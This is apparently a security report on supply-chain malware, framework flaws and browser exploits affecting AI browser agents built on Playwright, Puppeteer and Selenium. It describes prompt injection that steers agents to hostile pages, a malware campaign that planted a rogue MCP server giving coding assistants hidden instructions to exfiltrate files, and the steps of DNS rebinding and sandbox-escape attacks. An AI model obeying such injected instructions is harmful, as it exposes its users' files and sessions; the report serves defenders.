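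The same feed flagged `puppeteer-core` 25.0.1 ten minutes after that first flag, and `puppeteer` 25.0.1 on May 29. OSV's *MAL-2026-3655* (2026) had no withdrawal notice as of May 16, and OSV's *MAL-2026-5077* (2026) had none as of June 1. Both entries contain only the standard warning and describe no malicious behavior. A marketing site, ShieldedStack (2026), also listed two later official releases as malicious. It called `puppeteer-core` a typosquat of an "unknown" package, which makes little sense because `puppeteer-core` is the original.

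These were most likely false alarms too. Snyk's *puppeteer-core vulnerabilities* listed no known security issues for the package on May 17, four days after the flag. The feed wrongly flagged the `supabase` package on June 4 and corrected the error within three hours, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-5187* (2026). The Puppeteer team was also reworking the downloader in May, and large changes to packaged code can look suspicious. There was reason for extra suspicion that week, because a credential-stealing attack had just hit the TanStack web libraries and Mistral AI's official SDK, as SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) describes.

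Attackers have put malicious code in third-party add-ons for browser automation frameworks. OSV's *MAL-2026-5227* (2026) lists `autotel-playwright` as malware from June 5. OffSeq's *Malicious code in autotel-playwright (npm)* (2026) names version 0.4.32 and describes malware that then compromises other packages and repositories. OSV's *MAL-2025-47298* (2025) records that someone compromised `browser-webdriver-downloader` in September 2025 and added malicious code. Neither package is part of an official framework, but an add-on has the same permissions as the framework.

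### What malware finds on an agent's machine

The keys in an agent's environment variables are the easiest thing to steal, and a thief who has the key for the model provider can run models at the victim's expense. The LiteLLM malware also searched for SSH keys, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and credentials for the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. It sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, an official-looking address that does not belong to the project. The malware in `jscrambler` also queried the internal addresses where cloud machines get temporary credentials, so keeping keys out of files would not have been enough.

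A browser profile can be more valuable to an attacker than a key because it holds session cookies, which websites use to recognize visitors who have already logged in. Someone who copies a valid session cookie can often continue the session without the password or a second factor. The first `playwrite` package searched the profile folders of Chrome, Chromium and Firefox for cookies and saved logins. If an agent runs in its operator's main profile, its cookies and logins are in the folders that such malware searches. A separate profile in an unusual folder might escape a simple search, but code inside the agent's own process could find it or send commands to the browser as the framework does. The browser sandbox doesn't help because it uses operating-system restrictions to confine browser processes, and the package runs outside it.

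Malware can also use the AI tools on a machine to steal data. In February 2026, Socket found 19 lookalike npm packages, some imitating Claude Code and OpenClaw, in a campaign it called SANDWORM_MODE. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes how the packages added a rogue MCP server to the settings of several AI coding assistants, including Claude Code and Cursor. The server gave the assistants hidden instructions to read sensitive files and send out their contents. The malware also used any npm and GitHub tokens it found to spread to the victim's own projects.

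The SANDWORM_MODE packages worked like the libraries they imitated, and on ordinary machines they waited 48 to 96 hours before their second, more thorough search, so a short trial would have looked fine. They skipped the wait on build servers, which may exist only for minutes. They also installed a Git hook, a script that Git runs automatically during normal work, which could restore the malware after someone deleted it.

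### Install scripts and their limit

Install scripts, like the one that downloads Puppeteer's browser, run with the permissions of whoever started the installation, and transitive dependencies can have them too. Microsoft points out in its analysis that malicious code in such a script runs during `npm install` even if the victim's program never imports the package. A developer who installs the wrong package and removes it a minute later has already run the malicious code.

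Cline's unauthorized release, the Axios malware and the `jscrambler` stealer all depended on install scripts, so blocking those scripts would have protected a machine from these versions unless something else ran the planted files. Version 12 of npm, released in the summer of 2026, no longer runs install scripts automatically, but the attacks continued. *NPM Malware Compromises keyv and cacheable with 500M+ Weekly Downloads* (Raj, 2026) reports that on August 4 attackers published malicious versions of `keyv`, `flat-cache` and `file-entry-cache`, which together have more than 500 million downloads a week, and that these versions stole credentials at install time. Many machines evidently still run install scripts.

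Blocking install scripts disrupts a Playwright project little. If a team makes an exception for Puppeteer's script, that exception can also let a later, hijacked release run its own script. Using `puppeteer-core` avoids this risk.

npm's install-script controls don't protect Python packages. The `playwrightr` decoy carried its code in `setup.py`, which pip, Python's installer, can run when a package comes as source code. Telling pip to accept only prebuilt packages prevents this, but malicious code in the library itself still runs when the library is imported.

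The npm package `indexed-btree`, which imitated a legitimate data-sorting library called `sorted-btree`, used no install scripts. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) summarizes an analysis by the security company Checkmarx. The attacker hid the loader in the `set()` method, which programs call to store a value. The first call started a hidden script that collected details about the machine and sent them to a Slack channel and a Telegram bot. The script then assembled the next stage from encrypted pieces stored in a contract on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, where the npm registry could not remove them. Finally, the malware deleted its files and removed the trigger from the package's code.

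npm's statistics showed millions of downloads for the package in a short time. Automated downloads can inflate such figures, especially for an unknown package, so they do not tell how many people ran it. The campaign may have brought its operator 109 ether, about €231,000.

Checkmarx interprets `indexed-btree` as a response to npm's new restrictions. The timing makes this uncertain, because the attacker first uploaded the package on June 18, before the reports of npm 12 in July. The attacker may have seen the change coming or just preferred a quieter method. Blocking install scripts protects an agent host less than it protects a build server that only installs and packages code, because the agent host also runs the program, and importing the package or first calling one of its methods is enough to run the malicious code.

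### Trusted publishing and provenance

Long-lived publishing tokens are the weak point in the Cline and LiteLLM cases, and the registries now offer an alternative called trusted publishing. A project's maintainers register once which build pipeline may release its package, for example one workflow in one GitHub repository. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues a short-lived signed statement of the workflow's identity, and the registry accepts the upload if the statement matches the registered pipeline. According to ReversingLabs, developers no longer have to create, store and manage tokens in their pipelines.

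GitHub, which owns npm, had hoped projects would adopt the method gradually. Then, in September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud stole tokens and used them to spread through npm. GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages (*Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*) and urged projects to switch as soon as possible. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, called npm's version of the method promising but not ready for critical packages.

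A provenance attestation is a signed record, published with a package, of the repository, source version and workflow that produced it. Users can check it to trace the package back to public code. If a project's new release lacks the attestation that earlier ones had, that can be a warning, because a thief who uploads from another machine with a stolen token cannot produce a genuine attestation for the project's pipeline. After the Cline incident, Plate advised users to watch for a sudden absence of attestations, and maintainers to disable old tokens as well as turn on trusted publishing, since a token left active can still be stolen.

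An attestation records where a package was built, but an attacker can control that place. On June 1, 2026, attackers published more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages with a credential-stealing worm inside. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) describes how they used a compromised maintainer account to add a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches of the code. The workflow obtained valid publishing credentials from the real repository, so the packages carried valid provenance attestations. Red Hat had protected its main branch, but the attackers never touched it. Checking only that an attestation existed would not have exposed the attack, though comparing its branch with those of earlier releases could have.

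In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in npm's trusted publishing that it named SlugFest. Bloom found that npm linked a package to its GitHub repository's name instead of the permanent number that GitHub gives each repository. If an owner renames or deletes an account, someone else may be able to register the old name, create a repository under it and release a package that npm accepts as the original project's. The attacker does not need a stolen password or token.

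Bloom found more than 1,500 packages that were vulnerable to this attack, though not necessarily compromised, with over 10 million downloads in total. Bloom also reported blocking a customer's AI agent from installing one of them. GitHub released a fix on October 2, almost four months after Bloom reported the flaw.

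## What security flaws have been found in the frameworks themselves?

No official release of the three frameworks is known to have carried malicious code, but the frameworks have had ordinary security flaws. Excluding flaws in the browser engines, public databases list only a handful for Playwright and Selenium and none for Puppeteer's own code. One affected how Playwright downloaded browsers. In most of the others, the interface that programs use to control the browser accepted commands from anyone able to connect.

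The short list omits features that attackers can exploit, because projects don't usually request a CVE number for behavior they consider intended. Criminals used one such feature to break into Selenium servers in 2024.

### Installers downloaded without a certificate check

Playwright's `install` command can install regular Google Chrome or Microsoft Edge as well as the bundled browsers. On macOS, it used shell scripts to do this. According to GCVE's *GHSA-7MVR-C777-76HP* (2025), a copy of the GitHub advisory, five of these scripts downloaded packages with `curl` without checking the server's certificate. Each script then installed the package with administrator rights.

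Anyone who could intercept the connection, such as the operator of a hostile Wi-Fi network, could therefore impersonate Google or Microsoft and supply a different installer, which the Mac would run with full privileges.

The flaw mattered mainly for developers' laptops and Mac build machines, although the advisory's title suggests that it affected every browser Playwright downloads. All five scripts have `mac` in their names and install only Chrome and Edge, so a Linux server, or a Mac with only the bundled browsers, never ran them. Playwright's MCP server uses Google Chrome by default, so a developer trying it on a Mac without Chrome had a reason to run one of the scripts.

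Socket's automated tools found the flaw, and Socket researcher Jonathan Leitschuh reported it to Microsoft on September 10, 2025, and again through another channel the next day. Microsoft closed the second report the same day it was submitted, marking it "Complete - N/A". After Leitschuh posted about the flaw on LinkedIn, Microsoft published it on October 14 as CVE-2025-59288, with a fix in Playwright 1.55.1.

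Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS score of 5.3 out of 10, which is medium severity, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-59288* (2025). The GitHub advisory warns of full system compromise, and OSV's *GHSA-7mvr-c777-76hp* (2025) lists its score as 8.7. The gap comes mostly from one judgment about the damage the flaw can do. A CVSS score is calculated from answers to a fixed set of questions, three of which concern damage to confidentiality (whether outsiders can read data), integrity (whether they can change data or programs) and availability (whether the system keeps working). Microsoft answered that the flaw causes a high loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity or availability.

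That rating seems inconsistent with the flaw, since an attacker who swaps an installer changes the software on the machine. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-59288* describes an attacker injecting code or files. If integrity and availability are also rated high and Microsoft's other answers stay the same, the CVSS 3.1 formula gives 7.5. GitHub's 8.7 uses version 4.0 of the scale, so the two published scores are not directly comparable. Microsoft classified the flaw as spoofing, meaning impersonation of a server, and may have scored only the impersonation and not the installation that followed. Neither score reflects how few Playwright users ever ran the scripts.

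Updating Playwright makes later downloads safe, but it does not check a browser that an old script has already installed. If someone ran one of those scripts on an untrusted network, replacing the browser might not be enough, because a malicious installer with administrator rights could have changed anything on the machine.

### How a web page could reach a local MCP server

An agent program usually starts Playwright's MCP server itself and communicates with it through standard input and output. Alternatively, a user can start the server separately with a port number, and the agent program connects to it over HTTP. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9611*, only the HTTP mode was vulnerable.

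In that mode the server normally listens only on `localhost`, which other machines can't reach. But a browser on the same machine can reach it, and browsers run code from strangers. The browser's same-origin policy is supposed to make this safe by preventing a script on one site from reading responses from another. The policy identifies a site by its name, protocol and port, and it ignores the numerical address behind the name. DNS, the system that translates names into addresses, lets a domain's owner change that address at any time. An attack called DNS rebinding makes use of this:

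1. The victim opens a page on the attacker's domain. DNS supplies the address of the attacker's server and tells the browser to remember it only briefly.
2. While the page is open, the attacker changes the domain's address to 127.0.0.1, which on every computer means the computer itself.
3. A script on the page sends a request to the same domain. The browser looks up the name again and sends the request to the local MCP server.
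4. Because the name has not changed, the browser lets the script read the response.

The request still carries the attacker's domain name in two headers, `Host` and `Origin`, so a server can recognize and refuse it. The MCP specification requires servers to check `Origin`, but versions of Playwright's MCP server before 0.0.40 checked neither header. According to GCVE's *GHSA-6FG3-HVW7-2FWQ* (2026), attackers could access all of the server's tools. They could open pages, fill in forms and run JavaScript in a browser that might be logged in to the victim's accounts.

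Wiz describes an attack in which a developer is lured to a malicious page. A browser agent could open such a page in the developer's place, since it visits untrusted sites on the machine where its MCP server is listening.

According to the security company Miggo's analysis of the code change, version 0.0.40 checks the `Host` header against a list of permitted names and rejects other requests with an error. Leitschuh also reported this flaw, on October 9, 2025. Microsoft declined to assign a CVE number because it had already released the fix without announcing a security problem. Leitschuh published the details on November 17. VulnCheck, a company that can issue CVE numbers, assigned CVE-2025-9611, and OSV's *CVE-2025-9611* (2026) gives the record's date as January 7, 2026.

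For those three months, CVE data gave no sign that version 0.0.39 was dangerous. Teams that started the server with `@latest` already had the fix, but teams that had pinned an older version did not know they needed to upgrade.

Because the faulty code was in Playwright's main source repository, Snyk's *Exposed Dangerous Method or Function* (2026) also lists `playwright` versions before 1.56.0 as affected, whereas the GitHub advisory lists only the MCP package. A team that updated Playwright only to 1.55.1, for the certificate flaw, may still have the old server code, so 1.56.0 is the safer minimum.

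VulnCheck scored the flaw 7.2, based on a high loss of availability but low losses of confidentiality and integrity. Those last two ratings are mild for an agent with access to its user's email. The US government's record, NVD's *CVE-2025-9611 Detail* (2026), had no assessment of its own. The flaw's EPSS score, which estimates the probability that it will be exploited in the next 30 days, was low, at about 0.14% on Wiz's page and 0.84% on Snyk's. Snyk's page also includes a short proof of concept.

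The new check stops web pages, because browsers don't let scripts choose the `Host` header, but it doesn't stop ordinary programs, which can send any header. None of the server options on Playwright's configuration page sets a password. The same page suggests making the server listen on all network interfaces when it runs in a container. Anyone who can reach that port can then operate the browser unless a firewall blocks them. Another option makes all connected programs share one browser context, so a stranger would be working in the agent's logged-in session. Operators can also turn off the `Host` check by entering an asterisk as the permitted name, and may be tempted to do so when a legitimate connection fails.

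### Selenium Grid without a password

Selenium Grid has had the same kind of weakness for much longer, and attackers have exploited it in documented cases. To get a browser, a program sends the Grid a request with settings, called capabilities, which can include the browser's startup options and a user profile. By default, the Grid does not require a password.

A client that controls a browser can take control of the whole machine because some settings affect which programs run. One setting tells the Grid where to find Chrome on the disk, but a client can name another program instead. A client can also supply its own Firefox profile, which can specify the program that opens a given type of file. When the client sends Firefox to a file of that type, the program runs.

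In July 2024 the cloud security company Wiz described a campaign it called SeleniumGreed, in which attackers used the Chrome setting to start Python on Grids open to the internet. Python gave them a command line on the machine, which they used to install XMRig, a cryptocurrency miner. The Grid's user account could run commands as administrator without a password. The attackers used this access, then added a password requirement, presumably to keep competing miners out. They also ran parts of the campaign from other compromised Selenium machines, which made it harder to trace. Wiz estimated that the campaign had been running for more than a year.

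The attackers targeted the old version 3.141.59. Wiz confirmed that it could also run commands on the newest version then available, but did not publish the method. Other criminals exploited the same weakness. Dark Reading's *Hackers Proxyjack & Cryptomine Selenium Grid Servers* describes two attacks caught by a security company's honeypot, or decoy server. Besides mining cryptocurrency, the attackers targeted victims' internet bandwidth, which they can sell to people who want to hide where their traffic comes from.

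Wiz counted more than 30,000 Grids reachable from the internet, about half of them running version 3.141.59 or older. The figure for the older half covers internet addresses seen over a whole year, so fewer were probably online at any one time. There is no newer count. *SeleniumGreed* (2026), by LeakIX, a company that scans the internet for exposed services, describes open Grids as a recurring sight in February 2026 but gives no total.

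In LeakIX's tests, the Chrome route stopped working in version 4.11.0, released in 2023, when the Grid began replacing the client's program path with the one in its own configuration. LeakIX considers this a side effect of an unrelated change. The Firefox route worked on all six versions it tested, from 4.1.0 to 4.40.0, the latest at the time.

The researcher Jon Stratton had reported both routes to the Selenium project in May 2021. The developers replied that these were features, since the Grid exists to give its users full control of browsers. They improved the documentation and offered an optional username and password. Selenium's guide to the Grid now tells operators to protect it with a firewall, and warns that third parties could otherwise reach internal web applications and files or run their own programs.

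LeakIX concedes that the developers' position is reasonable, and it is for a test lab on a closed network. Filtering settings would break legitimate tests and still leave strangers in control of a browser. Starting the software without a password by default is harder to defend, because thousands of operators evidently never read the warning. The assumption of a closed network is also weaker for agents, because a browser on a Grid machine may be opening untrusted pages inside that network.

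An older flaw, CVE-2022-28108, was a bug in how the Grid itself handled requests. It allowed cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another server that trusts the visitor or the visitor's network. Browsers ask for a site's permission before sending it JSON, the data format the Grid uses, from a different site, but they send ordinary web form formats without asking. Rapid7's *Selenium chrome RCE* explains that Grid versions before 4.0.0-alpha-7 accepted these formats too. A page could therefore have sent commands to a Grid on a developer's own computer, even behind a firewall.

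Rapid7 published that explanation with a module for Metasploit, its toolkit for testing defenses. The module's path includes this CVE number, but LeakIX objects that the module attacks the Grid directly, with no web page involved. Defenders who look up the CVE may conclude that any version after 4.0.0-alpha-7 is safe from the module's attack, but the Chrome route remained open until 4.11.0.

Selenoid, an alternative to Selenium Grid, has no filter for either route, and its developers archived the project in December 2024. LeakIX expects no fix and recommends moving to maintained software.

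Selenium has few other entries in the databases. GCVE's *CVE-2023-5590* (2023) records a null pointer dereference, a programming error that typically crashes a program. In February 2026, Red Hat Bugzilla's *CVE-2026-25727 selenium-manager* (2026) recorded a flaw in `time`, one of Selenium Manager's Rust libraries, that could crash Selenium Manager. Fedora, a Linux distribution, closed the report a day after it was opened.

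### Why Puppeteer has no CVEs of its own

stack.watch's *Google Puppeteer*, a vulnerability tracker's page, lists no flaws from 2020 until the spring of 2026. The only earlier entry, from 2019, is really a flaw in Chrome's engine. The tracker warns that databases sometimes file vulnerabilities under another product's name, and flaws in Puppeteer's dependencies, such as `tar-fs`, have their own entries.

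This is partly because Puppeteer is a library inside the developer's own program and has no network server like Selenium Grid. It does, however, control Chrome through the browser's remote debugging protocol, which performs no authentication. Anyone who can connect to the debugging port can read pages and cookies and operate every open tab. CodeAnt AI's code scanner therefore has a rule that warns Puppeteer users against exposing the debugging interface too widely.

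By default, Chrome accepts connections to this port only from its own machine. Teams may change this when they run the browser and the agent in separate containers, because the two need to connect. Vulnerability databases won't list the exposed port, since Chrome is working as designed. When both programs run on the same machine, Puppeteer can communicate with Chrome through a private pipe instead, which leaves no port open.

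### An address check that read the wrong part

Agent libraries add their own controls on top of the framework, and these can fail too. Browser Use lets an operator list the domains an agent may visit, and it checks each address's domain against the list before opening it. Mudryi and colleagues found that in version 0.1.44 this check could read the wrong part of the address as the domain.

An attacker could get past Browser Use's check for permitted domains with a web address that includes a username and password, in the form `https://name:password@site`. To remove a port number such as `:8080`, the check discarded everything after the first colon in the part of the address that holds the login details and site name. In an address of this form, that left only the username. If the username was a permitted domain, the check approved the address, but the browser went to the site after the `@`.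 The code could have used Python's standard library to get the host name separately.

To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to get the agent to open such an address, for example with a prompt injection in a page the agent was reading. The address could lead to a hostile site or to a service on the agent's own machine, including an unprotected control interface like those described above. The flaw affected only operators who had set a list, since other operators' agents could already go anywhere. It bypassed what Mudryi and colleagues describe as the project's only security mechanism.

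*CVE-2025-47241* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists the flaw as published on May 3, 2025 and fixed in version 0.1.45, with a score of 4.0. Two days later the GitHub advisory rated it 9.3, according to OSV's *GHSA-x39x-9qw5-ghrf* (2025). The higher score suits an agent that is logged in to sensitive accounts and depends on the list to keep it away from hostile pages, while 4.0 is closer for an agent whose operator used the list only to keep it on task.

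Playwright's MCP server has similar lists of permitted and blocked sites, but its developers call them a convenience, "not a security boundary". They note that the lists do not affect redirects, so a permitted site can forward the browser to one that the operator meant to exclude.

A flaw published in August 2026 involved the same misplaced trust, this time inside a tool of `browse-mcp`, a third-party MCP server built on Playwright. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55557* (2026), the server's download tool saved files in any folder the caller named, without checking it. The caller is normally a language model that has just been reading web pages, so a successful prompt injection could let an attacker choose where a file is saved. The developers fixed this in version 0.8.2. In January, NewReleases' *microsoft/playwright-mcp v0.0.55* had announced that Playwright's own MCP server would restrict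 uploads to the agent's workspace and block `file://` addresses, which open files on the local disk.

### What an upgrade fixes

Upgrades fix coding errors, but they don't add a password to a control interface designed without one, so the operator has to restrict who can connect to it.

| Problem | Fixed in | What the operator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Playwright's Mac installers, CVE-2025-59288 | Playwright 1.55.1 | Check Macs that ran the old scripts on untrusted networks |
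| DNS rebinding, CVE-2025-9611 | Playwright MCP 0.0.40, Playwright 1.56.0 | Keep the port off shared networks and leave the `Host` check on |
| Cross-site requests to Selenium Grid, CVE-2022-28108 | Selenium 4.0.0-alpha-7 | Set a password and a firewall |
| Chrome route on an open Grid | Selenium 4.11.0 | Set a password and a firewall |
| Firefox route on an open Grid | No fix up to 4.40.0 | Set a password and a firewall |
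| Selenoid, both routes | No fix expected | Replace it |
| Chrome's open debugging port | Intended behavior | Keep it local or use a pipe |
| Browser Use's domain check, CVE-2025-47241 | Browser Use 0.1.45 | Restrict destinations at the network level too |
| File writes in `browse-mcp`, CVE-2026-55557 | `browse-mcp` 0.8.2 | Run it under an account with few file permissions |

None of the Playwright or Selenium entries in the table would have let a web page break into an isolated agent that uses the bundled browser and starts its MCP server through standard input and output. For anyone who runs a Grid, the Grid entries are the urgent ones, because criminals have already exploited that weakness and even a fully updated server can still be exposed.

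A team that has installed every fix may still be using a framework in a way its developers advise against. In November 2025, Playwright's *Networking and Security* began with the instruction "Never use Playwright or Playwright MCP to browse untrusted web content." It explained that Playwright is not a secure sandbox and that web content can escape the browser and run code on the machine. Selenium's warning covers who can reach the Grid, not which pages its browsers open.

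Playwright's instruction, taken literally, rules out open-ended tasks such as finding a restaurant. Playwright offers network lists for keeping an agent on trusted sites, but its developers decline to call them a security boundary. For isolation, Playwright's configuration page refers operators to permissions in the client, the agent program that decides which of the model's tool calls to carry out. Those permissions can stop a harmful tool call, but they don't protect against a page that attacks the browser directly.

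## What can a web page do to an agent running an out-of-date browser?

A web page can attack an agent without giving the model any instructions. The browser has to process the page's scripts, images, video and fonts, and a bug in the code that does this can let the page run an attacker's program. To break into an up-to-date browser with its protections on, an attacker usually needs two flaws that have no fix yet. If the browser is old, the attacker can use flaws that are already public, and many container deployments turn off the sandbox, the protection that makes the second flaw necessary.

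### From a page to the machine

Chrome splits its work among several processes. A renderer process handles a page's contents and runs its JavaScript in an engine called V8. A more privileged browser process manages resources that pages should not access directly, such as files on disk.

Chrome's developers wrote much of this software in C++, which leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. Two kinds of mistake are especially common. In a use after free, a program keeps using memory after releasing it, when an attacker may already have put other data there. In a type confusion, a program handles one kind of object as if it were another, and may, for example, treat a number chosen by the page as a memory address. Google's notices from October 2026 list both mistakes in V8, and several uses after free in Chrome's media code.

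A full attack usually goes through four steps:

1. The browser opens a hostile page, and a script or media file on it triggers the error.
2. The attacker has arranged the contents of memory so that the error gives control of the renderer process.
3. Code running in the renderer uses a second flaw, in the browser process or the operating system, to escape the browser sandbox.
4. The attacker's code now has the permissions of the account that runs the browser. It can read files, copy cookies or install malware.

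The browser sandbox uses operating-system restrictions to confine the renderer, so code that has taken over a page still can't open files or start programs by itself. Chrome also tries to keep different websites in separate renderers, which makes it harder for one site's page to read another's data.

Security researcher Arni Hardarson reported a use-after-free bug in Chrome's XML code in 2026. According to Information Age's *Melbourne researcher discovers Chrome bug in 27yo code*, loading a crafted page was enough to trigger it in Hardarson's tests, with nothing to install or approve. An attacker could potentially read or change data available to the sandboxed process but would generally need another flaw to install malware.

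Researchers have found flaws that cross the sandbox. In early 2026, Google used its Gemini model to search Chrome's code and found a flaw more than 13 years old that would have let a hijacked renderer make the browser process read local files. On November 23, Google fixed a critical flaw in Variations, the component it uses to test new features on some users. A crafted page could have used this flaw to run code outside the sandbox, according to Clubic's *Google corrige une rare faille critique dans Chrome*. Google staff had found it in late August, and the company reported no attacks.

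### Why an agent is easier to reach than a person

An attacker can exploit a flaw in an agent's browser by publishing a page that matches a common task and waiting for an agent to visit, because agents follow links and search results unattended, sometimes for hours. To use the same flaw against a person, the attacker has to lure that person to the page.

Prompt injection is a more direct way for an attacker to get the agent to load a malicious page. The attacker could post a comment on a reputable site claiming that the full price list is at another address, and the model might open that address because its task involves opening pages. A model that reliably refuses to send emails or reveal passwords for a stranger may still follow an ordinary link. Once the page has loaded, the exploit no longer depends on the model's output.

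An agent may also give an unreliable exploit more chances to work. Failed exploits often crash the page. A person may leave after repeated crashes, but agent software may reload the page, and the crash can look like any other failed step in its logs.

An agent's logged-in sessions make it a valuable target. IANS's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026) warns that browser agents work inside trusted user sessions and often have access to several connected systems. It describes two flaws in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension that could let a malicious extension make Claude act without the user's approval. The Hacker News had reported an earlier flaw in an Anthropic extension that could let an attacker steal access tokens and send emails as the victim. Anthropic fixed it by tightening a check on which site could send the extension messages.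 A browser update would not have removed these flaws because they were in extensions. However, an attacker who escapes the sandbox of a logged-in agent's browser could gain similar access.

Browser features made for agents can have flaws too. Google's September 8 *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) includes a fix for an information leak in WebMCP, which lets pages offer tools to a model. Google rated the leak medium severity.

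### The sandbox that containers switch off

Chromium on Linux builds its sandbox partly from namespaces, a feature that gives a process its own restricted view of the system. Docker, the most common container software, normally stops programs in a container from creating namespaces. It does this with a seccomp profile, a list of the requests a program may make to the operating system. Chromium's sandbox also doesn't work when the browser runs as root, the administrator account, which many containers use by default.

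The browser usually fails to start, and someone searches for the error and finds the startup option `--no-sandbox`. The browser works with that option, and the team moves on. *Always run Chrome/Chromium with the sandbox*, from the unofficial Puppeteer Guide, calls it the most dangerous mistake in a Puppeteer deployment to treat this option as normal.

Playwright's container instructions, *Docker*, describe the official image as intended only for testing and development, and advise against using it to visit untrusted websites. The image runs browsers as root by default, which disables the Chromium sandbox. Playwright considers this acceptable for tests of trusted sites. For crawling and scraping, it recommends a separate user account and Docker's default seccomp profile with added permission to create namespaces. Playwright gave the same advice in its instructions for version 1.57.

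Following those instructions may not be enough. In an early commit, Playwright's developers made the library pass `--no-sandbox` to Chromium by default, explaining that many users struggled with the sandbox, that fixing it required a special seccomp profile, and that most ended up using `--no-sandbox` anyway. If a team's release still has this default, the separate account and the profile allow the sandbox to run but don't turn it on. A team whose agent visits the open web should explicitly set Playwright's `chromiumSandbox` launch option to `true`.

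Puppeteer leaves the browser's sandbox on, so the browser fails to start in a container that isn't set up for it. According to the README of *docker puppeteer*, a project for running Puppeteer securely in containers, Puppeteer's documentation "strongly discourages" turning the sandbox off with `--no-sandbox` but appears to recommend starting the container with `SYS_ADMIN`, a broad set of administrator powers. This lets the sandbox work but weakens the container's isolation. The README instead recommends a seccomp profile like Playwright's, which permits only the few extra system calls that Chromium needs.

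Selenium passes the browser the startup options each program requests. On a shared Grid, one client can therefore start Chrome with the sandbox and another without it, and the Grid's operator may not notice.

Ready-made browser containers can disable Chrome's sandbox without giving operators a choice. In an older GitHub discussion, *Start browser with sandbox enabled*, a user of one such container could not start Chrome with its sandbox. The maintainer replied that the software always added the option to disable it because the container came without a seccomp profile. Browserless, which sells hosted browsers, says in *Three ways you can run Playwright in Docker* that disabling the sandbox is acceptable only for someone who fully trusts every page. An agent on the open web can't meet that condition. Operators can check whether the sandbox is disabled by looking for `--no-sandbox` in the running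 browser's command line.

### Flaws that attackers used first

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists. On November 9, 2026, Google fixed the eighth Chrome zero-day exploited that year (Kovacs, 2026, *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year*). *Google Patches Eighth Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) also reports eight for 2025. The Hacker News gives the same number for 2025 but includes flaws that researchers had only demonstrated, so attackers may have used fewer than eight.

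| Fixed in 2026 | Flaw | Error | Part of Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | CVE-2026-2441 | Use after free | CSS, which controls page styling |
| April | CVE-2026-5281 | Use after free | Dawn, a graphics component |
| June | CVE-2026-11645 | Out-of-bounds read and write | V8 |
| September | CVE-2026-85046 | Type confusion | V8 |
| September | CVE-2026-87491 | Out-of-bounds write | V8 |
| November | CVE-2026-125350 | Use after free | XML |

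The other two, CVE-2026-3909 and CVE-2026-3910, date from March (Markovic, 2026, *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)*). An out-of-bounds write, a third kind of memory error, happens when a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. All the errors in the table are in code that processes web content.

The XML flaw came from `libxslt`, a library written in 1999 that converts XML documents into web pages. Apple's WebKit also uses it, so Playwright's WebKit build could have the same flaw, depending on its version and how it uses the library. Google announced in October 2025 that it would drop this conversion feature from Chrome, and did so on November 17, 2026, about a week after fixing the zero-day. Information Age credits Hardarson with reporting the exploited flaw, but IBTimes Australia credits an anonymous researcher and says Hardarson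 reported a second flaw in the same component. Hardarson's tests may therefore describe a related flaw, not the one attackers used.

According to public descriptions, an attacker could use the February flaw or either September flaw to run code "inside" the sandbox. BugsToday's *Chrome Just Patched Another Zero-Day. Attackers Were Already Using It* (2026), for example, describes CVE-2026-85046 this way. In a browser started with `--no-sandbox`, the same code would run with the permissions of the browser's account, and the attacker would not need a second flaw to escape the sandbox. Severity ratings assume an ordinary installation, so a flaw that Google rates high because the sandbox contains it can be critical when the sandbox is off.

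Google fixed the February flaw two days after receiving the report and the November flaw after three. It took 33 days to fix CVE-2026-87491, which it had rated medium and paid the researcher $2,500 for reporting. When Google released the fix, it said that an exploit already existed in the wild. It doesn't say when the attacks began, so an agent could have been exposed for part of those 33 days even with every available update installed.

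Google's notices do not identify attackers or victims, and Google did not answer when Information Age asked what the November attacks involved. None of the reports on the eight flaws cited above mentions an attack on a browser agent or any other automated browser. This is only weak evidence that none happened, because Google publishes so little about the attacks and operators who delete each container after use may also delete the traces. Criminals did attack automated browsers in the SeleniumGreed campaign, but they got in through open control servers, not web pages. The threat described here is technically well founded, but public evidence does not show that anyone has carried it out against an agent.

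### What a fix gives away

An attacker can target an out-of-date browser through flaws that newer versions have already fixed. Chromium's source code is public, so anyone can compare the code before and after a fix and see which check was missing or which memory the browser released too early. An attack on a flaw after its fix becomes public is called an N-day attack.

Google may restrict access to a bug report until most users have the fix, and for longer if other projects depend on the same faulty library. This protects people whose Chrome updates itself. The bundled browser on an agent's server doesn't affect when most users are up to date, so it may still contain the flaw when Google opens the report.

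The code for a fix can become public before the update that delivers it to users. In *Fresher features, faster fixes*, which announced Chrome's move to a two-week release cycle, Mason and Ravichandran (2026) wrote that Google wants to shorten this gap, though faster releases help only the systems that install them. They also wrote that AI tools and community reports were producing more fixes to deliver.

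Cyber Security News reports that in April 2026 a researcher used Anthropic's Claude Opus to build a working N-day exploit chain against V8 and aimed it at the Discord desktop app, which included an outdated Chromium. VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* connects the experiment with CVE-2026-5873, which Google had fixed in Chrome 147, and infers that stronger coding models could shorten the time between a fix and a practical exploit. This was one experiment by someone who already knew the subject, so it doesn't show what a beginner could do. But a framework's bundled browser can fall behind as Discord's did, and an attacker could work from the public fix in the same way.

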